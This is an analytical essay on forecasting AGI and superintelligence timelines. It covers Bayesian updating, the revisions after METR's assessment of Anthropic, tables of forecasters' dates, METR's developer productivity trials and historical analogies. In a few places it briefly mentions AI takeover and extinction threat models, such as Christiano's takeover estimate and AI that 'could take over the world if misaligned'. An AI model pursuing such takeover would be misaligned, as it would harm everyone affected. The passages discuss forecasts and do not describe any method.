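Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress is on a fast path and an 80 percent chance that it is on a slow one, so the odds of the fast path are 1 to 4. A new measurement then gives a result that had a 15 percent chance of appearing on the fast path and a 1 percent chance on the slow one. The result was unlikely on either path, but it was 15 times as likely on the fast one. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 15 to 4, which raises the probability of the fast path to 79 percent.

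Measurements can also be bad. Suppose there is an even chance that this one is uninformative, in which case the same result would appear 5 percent of the time on either path:

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the result if the measurement is informative | 15% | 1% |
| Chance of the result if it is uninformative | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of the result | 10% | 3% |

The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3.3. The odds become 10 to 12, and the probability rises only to about 45 percent.

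The result is also evidence about whether the measurement is informative. An informative measurement had a 3.8 percent chance of producing this result, averaged over the two paths, and an uninformative one had a 5 percent chance. The probability that the measurement is uninformative therefore rises from 50 to 57 percent. A very surprising result should make people somewhat more suspicious of the method that produced it.

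Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. If someone at 79 percent reads a newspaper article about the measurement and multiplies the odds by 15 again, they reach 98 percent without learning anything new.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues had a surprise of this kind in November 2026. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up, a result that had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model.

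The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different settings. Lifland and colleagues first kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and in those runs the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because with both requirements the speed-up grew more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

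Filtering is Bayesian revision within a model. It shifts weight toward the settings that made the observation likely. But it cannot give weight to an explanation that none of the settings includes, such as a missing bottleneck or an error in the 1.7 figure. When fewer than one run in 25 matches the observation, such explanations deserve serious attention. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

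They also compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, using only the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much more AI helps research with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
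| Extending how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027, if such an explosion is possible |

Several of these methods ignore further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. The method based on what staff say may give a date that is too early, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

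Most of these dates fall in 2027, when all the forecasters now expect a SAR. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data about itself. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, it would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.24, barely above the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May.

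The revision was still in the right direction. A speed-up of 1.7 is more likely if full automation of AI research is near than if it is far off, and filtering is a reasonable way to work out what that implies. The size of the revision should depend on how often the same evidence would appear without fast automation. Tadepalli's alternative explanations, such as extra computing power for experiments and inflated reports from staff, correspond to the uninformative measurement in the example. Someone who finds them plausible should revise their estimate much less than someone who doesn't.

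### Kokotajlo's changing dates

The November revision was the latest of many. AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018:

| When he gave it | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
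| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The first two dates are rough guesses based on the 30 and 40 percent chances he gave for 2040. The event he was forecasting also changed. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", the 2023 forecast was for when AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and the January 2026 date is for TED-AI.

In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later, partly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that AI would have more left to do after reaching high benchmark scores. He also thought that slower gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably influenced his intuitions. Another reason was that by November 2025 progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2026 he moved his forecasts back earlier, and by August he gave a SAR even odds of arriving before 2029.

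Press reports made the lengthening of timelines look larger than it was. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the new model's date with 2027, which had been judged the most likely year at the time *AI 2027* came out. The new date also came from Lifland's settings, which the model's website then showed by default, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### What a run of revisions can show

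A forecaster who expects to have a higher probability next month should raise it now. In the example with the fast and slow paths, the forecaster has a 3.8 percent chance of seeing the surprising result and moving from 20 to 79 percent, and a 96.2 percent chance of not seeing it and moving down to 17.7 percent. Weighted by how likely they are, the two outcomes average 20 percent, because the unlikely large rise balances the likely small fall.

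This rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can move later simply because years pass without AGI. A few small delays in the median therefore don't indicate a mistake. But Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later during 2025, and a year passing without AGI probably explains only part of that change.

Quiet years favour later dates, so a long run of moves to earlier dates is more suspicious. Lifland's medians went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each of the five moves had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been one in 32. This suggests that Lifland was updating too slowly. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought the people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them, and in 2022 he admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.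 Even so, a reader who expected another earlier date in April 2025 would have been wrong at first, since Lifland's next two moves were to 2033 and 2035.

Too much movement in a forecast can also be a bad sign. If a coherent forecaster starts with probability *p* and revises it until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting from 50 percent, that is 0.25, or slightly less than three swings of 30 percentage points. Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 about a 50 percent chance in January 2025 and between 10 and 27 percent in early 2026. If he was back near 50 percent in November, he had made two swings of roughly 30 points, which add up to 0.18. The final move to 0 or 100 percent will add another 0.25, for a total of about 0.43. This weakly suggests overreaction, because the formula gives an average and one person's path can easily exceed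 it.

Whether new evidence moves a forecast earlier or later depends on what the forecaster expected. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had described, so Kokotajlo moved his forecast later. Todd found that most other forecasters had expected too little progress over an 18-month period that included much of 2025. Both findings can be right because the actual pace lay between the two expectations.

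Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shorter timelines that followed METR's assessment are a step in the right direction, but that many people should have updated sooner. He asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" This is a good objection to anyone who already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their pace. But AI companies have reasons to describe their progress as fast whether or not it is, so their statements have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than METR's findings do. People who discounted the companies' claims could reasonably have waited for outsiders to check them.

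Tadepalli sees a different problem, and in late November he called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but became less comfortable with that position as he thought about them and saw new evidence. One way to test for asymmetry is to ask whether the people who shortened their timelines would have lengthened them if METR had found no acceleration. If not, they broke the rule about expected changes, because one result could only shorten their timelines and the other would have left them unchanged. The same test applies to sceptics who would have treated a slow result as confirmation but explain away a fast one.

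### Who expects what now

In November 2026, several other people and groups also gave earlier dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the shift, in which the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

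Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported that month. He uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. TED-AI has to beat top experts, which is much harder, so someone could accept Legg's estimate and still think TED-AI is far less likely to arrive by then.

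Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is among the forecasters with later dates. Forethought reports that his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts his views with Lifland's. The two disagree mainly about what benchmark results show, and much less about how fast scores will rise, so another year of rising scores might not reduce their disagreement.

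| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
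| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | November 2026 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median of 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Spring 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median of 2045 | Reported in spring 2026 |

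Averaging the dates in this table would be meaningless because they describe different events. Some of the disagreements are also smaller than they look. Tadepalli rejects the prediction of "superintelligence in 2027", but he uses "superintelligence" to mean TED-AI. Someone who gives TED-AI a 35 percent chance of arriving by then, the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range, also thinks it unlikely.

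Anyone pooling forecasts has to put those that assume a condition, such as no slowdown in development, on the same basis as those that don't. For example, if someone gives a SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 25 percent chance to a slowdown that would prevent it, their overall chance is 0.75 × 60, or 45 percent.

### Broad timelines and the case for narrowing them

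In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (spring 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have a distribution that covers both short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow range has to believe that the others are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Ord points out that among equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

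His other argument is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every distribution had at least 50 years between its 10th and 90th percentiles. That year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different median dates for the automation of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Ord suggests that averaging the three would be reasonable.

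Ord thinks some apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution, which gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

The strongest reason to narrow such a distribution is that disagreement matters less when people have seen different evidence. Erdil's 2045 and Ord's 2038 predate METR's assessment, and the 2023 forecasts are older still, so none of them reflects what METR found. Todd's finding that most groups erred on the slow side is another reason to doubt that the truth lies in the middle of the older forecasts. But Tadepalli and Lifland both studied METR's assessment closely and still disagree, so the new evidence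 has not resolved all of the disagreement.

We can use Ord's numbers to estimate how much the evidence might change a forecast. If the fast path means transformative AI within five years, Ord gives it a probability of 20 percent. Applying the cautious likelihood ratio of 3.3 from the earlier example raises that to 45 percent. The total probability of later dates falls from 80 percent to 55, with each date's share reduced in proportion. If Ord's curve rises evenly between 2031 and 2038, the median moves from 2038 to late 2032. But the chance that transformative AI is more than a century away only falls from 10 percent to about 7, so the 80 percent interval still covers many decades.

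On these assumptions, the evidence moves the median by more than five years and leaves the distribution broad. The likelihood ratio is invented, and a higher one would shift more probability to the next few years. Shrinking the long tail would take evidence about what could cause decades of delay. Ord suggests, for example, that AI may still lack several abilities that no current benchmark measures, and that growth in spending and chip production may slow before AI acquires them. METR assessed how fast one company is improving AI on well-specified tasks, so its assessment is much weaker evidence of how many abilities are still missing.

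## Speculation and data compared

Every attempt to forecast superintelligence has a limit like that of METR's assessment. People can check claims that stay close to measurements, but those claims are narrower than a forecast of when superintelligence might arrive, which people can seldom check before they have to act.

### How much a checkable claim can tell

Let *Q* be the claim people care about and *C* a claim they can check sooner. The rules of probability connect the two:

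chance of *Q* = (chance that *C* is true × chance of *Q* if *C* is true) + (chance that *C* is false × chance of *Q* if *C* is false)

Suppose *Q* is the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2035, and *C* is the claim that by the end of 2027 AI will complete half of a set of programming tasks that each take an expert a month. A forecaster gives *C* a 60 percent chance, and thinks *Q* is 40 percent likely if *C* is true and 25 percent likely if *C* is false. The forecaster's overall probability for *Q* is then 34 percent.

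When the results come in, that figure will move to 40 or 25 percent. Better measurement can make people more certain about *C*, but it can't show whether 40 and 25 were the right numbers, because nobody has a record of how often superintelligence follows such a result. Another forecaster could accept the same measurement and give *Q* a 5 percent chance.

The forecaster could choose a more demanding *C*, such as AI running all of a company's AI research for six months without human help. If that happened, the chance of *Q* might rise to 80 percent. But the forecaster would probably learn the result later and have less time to act on it. The most informative *C* is *Q* itself, but people could check it only once superintelligence had arrived.

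Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. Computing power is necessary for more capable AI, but even a perfect record of it would not show how much is enough.

### The step that nobody has tested

Each way of forecasting superintelligence includes at least one step from what people have observed to something they have not:

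| Method | What people can check | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from premises | Whether the conclusion follows | Whether the premises hold for minds that nobody has built |
| Base rates | How often similar things have happened | Whether superintelligence belongs in the same group |
| Trend extrapolation | How fast the measured quantity has grown | Whether the growth will continue, and what level is enough |
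| Models of AI research | How fast AI is improving now | Whether progress will keep feeding on itself beyond the human level |
| Surveys and crowds | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Whether that accuracy extends to a distant event with no precedent |

Predicting that superintelligence is far away also requires going beyond the data. For example, someone might infer from the mistakes AI makes today that it will still be making them in 2040.

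Researchers can sometimes test part of an extrapolation. For example, METR's tasks in designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments reduced, but did not eliminate, the need to extrapolate from programming to judgement.

### A careful trial that dated quickly

Staying close to the data can correct confidently held beliefs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR of whether AI tools made programmers faster.

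The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not appear to raise productivity just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

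The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

In one trial, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine learning specialists a 38 percent cut.

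The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that the developers already knew the code well and that the AI was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI might speed up even these developers. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

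METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results the following February:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

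METR considered the new figures unreliable, mainly because the developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

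The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour a large gain, and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent.

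Surveys are quicker than trials but depend on self-assessment, which the first trial had called into question. In May 2026 METR published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

The trial measured the 19 percent slowdown with AI tools that few programmers use now, but Sarma and colleagues were still citing it in early 2026 as evidence about how quickly AI will transform the economy. The trial also found that people misjudge how much AI helps them. That remains a good reason to discount self-reports, although experience with the tools may have made people's estimates more accurate.

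### What electrification can show

History provides data about changes that no trial could cover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call such technologies "normal", but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that this doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades.

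Factories were slow to gain much from electrification because they first had to be reorganized. Steam-powered factories drove their machines with belts and shafts connected to one large engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work. That required new buildings, new skills and managers willing to try a different layout.

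Steam power had spread slowly for similar reasons. According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and using steam fully meant moving workers into factories.

An analogy like this is evidence if we know what caused the outcome in the old case and can check whether the same cause is present in the new one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, attribute the old outcome to how fast people and organisations change. Hospitals, courts and schools still have to change their procedures before they can use AI fully, so this part of the comparison is convincing.

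Current economic data fit the analogy but are only weak evidence for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on overall productivity appeared small so far. Suppose people who expect a slow transformation would have given this result a 95 percent chance, and people who expect a fast one starting in 2028 would have given it 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the result should barely change anyone's estimate of which is more likely.

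The analogy becomes speculative when applied to AI that could remove the causes of the delay. An electric motor could not redraw a factory's floor plan or train its workers. In an invented example, a 30-year delay consists of ten years working out better methods, ten waiting for old equipment to wear out and ten persuading people to change. If AI did only the first part ten times faster, the delay would still be 21 years. If AI also helped people start new companies that had no old equipment or habits, much of the other 20 years could disappear. Nobody knows how much of the delay very capable AI could remove.

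*AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly objects that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies, since something unprecedented could also begin slowly. Narayanan (2026) accepts a related limit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the normal-technology framework unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. We cannot tell from electrification whether that will happen. An AI company could also reorganise its own research within months while hospitals and schools took decades, so slow adoption elsewhere is only weak evidence that superintelligence is far away.

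Predictions about AI depend on which past invention people compare it to. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but productivity growth returned to normal once nearly everyone had it. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to a long series of further inventions. The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. A forecast based only on the dynamo leaves out AI's effect on research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion.

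### Tested concepts and new ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far to trust past cases in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson's post *Test Near, Apply Far* argues that new concepts are easy to invent, so people should first test them where they have plenty of data. On subjects they know little about, such as the distant future, they should rely on concepts that have already worked elsewhere. For example, an astronomer who explains empty regions of the universe with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Hanson trusted what economists had learned about growth and innovation more than a new theory of machines improving themselves.

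Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a good guide only when the new case has the same causes. For example, a company can use its previous software projects to predict how long the next one will take. If the causes change, people can't agree on which past cases are similar, and many concepts fit the old data equally well but lead to different predictions about the new case.

The data for Moore's law fit a rule of one doubling per two calendar years and a rule of one doubling per two years of researchers' thinking equally well, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. If the researchers were AIs running on the chips, and chip speed also doubled each time, each doubling would still take two years under the first rule, but under the second it would take half as long as the one before, which gives Solomonoff's shrinking intervals.

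Hanson's rule guards well against attractive but unsupported theories, but someone who follows it strictly will miss any change that really is new. Yudkowsky's approach allows for such changes but gives little protection against mistakes in reasoning. He partly accepted this limitation, recommending only loose, qualitative conclusions in such cases, not precise dates.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has clearly won their debate. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might suddenly race ahead of everyone else, but the leading systems have come from large companies that spend billions of dollars and stay fairly close to one another. Hanson admired Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, but today's systems learn from data.

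AI self-improvement is easier to test by Hanson's standard than it was in 2008, because researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research, though only for current systems.

### Scepticism about speed, and answers that come too late

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tries to separate the well-supported parts of the case for superintelligence from the rest. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

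Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics acknowledge how fast AI is improving and do not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. They doubt the speed and scale that the three claims predict. Williams thinks even the best of these doubts are not decisive and do not undermine the predicted direction.

Separating direction from timing is useful, but it makes the claim weaker. "AI will take over more of AI research" is easier to support than "AI will take over nearly all of it by 2028", but the first claim is compatible with superintelligence in 2030 or 2100. Agreement about direction is a reason to prepare, but a government can't use it to work out whether it has two years or fifty.

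Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, worries that such answers will come too late. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. He says the number is imprecise and reflects how many basic disagreements remain unresolved. He doesn't expect people to resolve them before it is too late to change course, so he calls for a pause in AI development now. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly warns that people may not learn the timing until it is too late for countries to respond.

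Irving's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it does not justify 50 percent in particular. Unresolved disagreements are also compatible with 10 or 90 percent, and outsiders cannot check how Irving weighed them.

Some of the evidence may also be available before the final answers. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Tom Reed, summarising an interview with Irving, reports that Irving's largest uncertainty about timing is whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily verified answers than at those requiring judgement and long-term planning. Researchers can measure that gap now. The safety question is harder to test early, because all the evidence for companies' methods comes from models that are still worse than humans in important respects.

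### Three disagreements and the evidence on each

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the dispute about AGI to three questions and describe what would help answer each one:

| Question | What to observe | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** Will more computing power and data be enough, or does AGI need new approaches? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can solve unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long series of steps | It is hard to distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated use of familiar patterns |
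| **Diffusion:** How quickly would AGI transform the economy and society? | How systems far more capable than today's cope with regulation, liability and reorganisation | Current adoption figures fit both slow and fast diffusion |
| **Speed of gain:** How fast will AI improve after it reaches human level at key tasks? | What share of leading AI research AI does, using companies' code records and productivity data | More automation may only keep progress at its old pace, and most of the data are private |

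The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on the first question, since nobody had solved the problem before. But computers can check proofs, so the proof is weaker evidence about problems without clear right answers. METR's assessment of Anthropic bears on the third question, and it measured the pace of improvement as well as the use of AI. The second question may be the hardest to answer early, because the most useful observations require the systems whose effects people are trying to predict.

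The same events can also count as a fast or a slow takeoff depending on how speed is defined. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so people would notice it. But AI could go from human level to superintelligence inside a company before the economic figures changed much. That takeoff would be fast measured by capability, even if the economy later met Christiano's definition of slow.

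### Making speculation easier to correct

A forecaster can make a speculative claim more useful by stating the untested assumptions behind it. For example, someone who predicts superintelligence by 2032 might explain that they expect AI to take over research by 2028, and each doubling of its ability to then take less time than the last. Critics can check these two assumptions separately, whereas they would have little to examine in the prediction alone.

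The next task is to find early signs that are much more likely if the claim is true than if its rivals are. Suppose a forecaster who expects fast diffusion gives a 40 percent chance that American output per hour will grow by more than 4 percent in both 2028 and 2029, about twice the usual rate. A forecaster who expects slow diffusion gives it 4 percent. If growth is that fast in both years, the evidence favours fast diffusion by ten to one. If it isn't, the evidence favours slow diffusion by only 96 to 60, or 1.6 to one, which is too weak to show that fast diffusion is wrong.

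Forecasters should also state in advance what would change their minds and by how much. METR collected predictions before its first trial, so the experts could not claim later that they had expected a slowdown. Kokotajlo similarly wrote a scenario in 2021 about AI up to 2026. Williams notes that it has held up surprisingly well, though people are more likely to remember scenarios that hold up.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close, because at the latest doubling time, a time horizon of one working week would grow to three weeks in about six months.

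Before then, someone would have to decide whether a 50 percent success rate is enough and whether test projects count or only real ones. Otherwise, the two sides could disagree in 2027 about whether the same result met the trigger.

Some theories predict few early signs. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way while it is still too weak to be dangerous. If so, a year without such behavior is hardly evidence against the theory, though it isn't evidence for it. People who hold the theory can still make testable predictions about its other parts, such as whether AI research will keep speeding up as AI does more of the work.

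## Researchers who decline to forecast

Some researchers decline to give a date or a probability for the arrival of superintelligence. Some of them fear it could come very soon, although people often interpret their refusal to forecast as scepticism. They decline for different reasons, so a good answer to one researcher's reason may be irrelevant to another's.

Researchers count as declining to forecast only if they have explicitly refused to give a forecast. Those who have never published a date may have a firm private estimate, or may never have been asked.

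### Five reasons for giving no date

Some people think the question has no clear meaning. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. They expect no such moment for AGI, because they think that no level of capability has special significance and that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

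Others think nobody could justify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this about forecasts of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

An institution may see its job as setting out possibilities. Sarma and colleagues state that their RAND review "does not endorse a specific forecast or scenario". They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack while still debating how likely it is.

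Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about what superintelligence would do, but not about when it would arrive. They write on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that they "do not pretend to be able to make hard calls". They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test six years later.

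Finally, a researcher may decline to forecast because they feel unqualified. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), suggests that his wisest course might be to admit that "I'm not and have never been a prognosticator" and to keep refusing to forecast. He had already made a forecast, though, and the same post explains it. He put the chance that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity at 2 percent, which he jokingly describes as the geometric mean of his rationalist friends' 50 percent and his other friends' 0.1 percent.

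| Reason for declining | What the person can still forecast | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The target is ill-defined | Specific milestones | A definition that people can test |
| No probability is justified | Events similar to ones with known results | Relevant past cases or a tested theory |
| The institution's job is to set out scenarios | Where a trend leads if it continues | A different job |
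| Only the outcome is predictable | What happens if someone builds the system | Knowledge of which steps remain |
| The subject is outside the person's expertise | Subjects the person knows | A forecaster with a better record |

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI researcher Peter Norvig says he finds some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic, but admits that Kurzweil's record is better than his own and increasingly leans towards Kurzweil's view. Deferring in this way is reasonable if the record concerns similar questions. Readers can check whether it does, so they can evaluate his position more easily than a refusal to forecast.

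### Scenarios without odds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI for policymakers, contains no date for AGI. It describes four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
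| Progress slows | Works like a useful assistant | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

The report calls all four plausible and gives no odds, noting that there is little consensus among experts on which is most likely. It does include other people's probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters.

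The report also makes a conditional projection that AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if time horizons at 80 percent success kept doubling every seven months. In May 2026, three months after the report came out, METR published a figure of just over three hours, so the trend was already ahead of that projection.

Readers can't check the scenarios in the same way. The first assumes that progress hits fundamental limits after 2025, which the advances of 2026 make much less likely, but the report gave no probability that readers could lower. Without odds, readers may also treat the four scenarios as equally likely. That would imply a 25 percent chance of AI matching or surpassing people by 2030, a figure nobody has defended.

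Although Sarma and colleagues endorse no forecast in their RAND report, they consider the general shift towards earlier forecasts a robust signal and advise planners to take short timelines seriously.

### Whether AGI is a coherent target

Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in each of the three usual kinds of definition. Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depend as much on the world as on the system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on inner workings, such as real understanding, rely on things that are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores are flawed because developers can raise scores without making a system more useful.

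Company leaders also have a strong incentive to choose a definition of AGI that their next system meets, because they have promised AGI within a few years and may lose money if they don't deliver it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived.

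AI's uneven abilities also make forecasting difficult. A system may write expert-level code and fail at simple physical reasoning, so there is no single quantity to track. Sarma and colleagues argue that a definition requiring expert performance at every task is still coherent, since AI meets it when its weakest ability reaches that level. They concede that progress towards it would be hard to judge. AI that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to meeting the definition or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent require.

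Sarma and colleagues also consider a deeper version of the objection. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described young fields in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. If the study of intelligence is such a field, more data may not resolve the disputes, and people may have to wait for a new idea that changes the question.

This objection is strong against asking "When will AGI arrive?" but much weaker against forecasting in general. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), who considers the term AGI almost useless, recommends naming the specific milestone expected to change everything, such as fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for AI that repeatedly improves itself, and note that this could happen long before or long after AGI. They must therefore think it would happen at some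 particular time, even if nobody can predict when.

### The argument against probabilities of extinction

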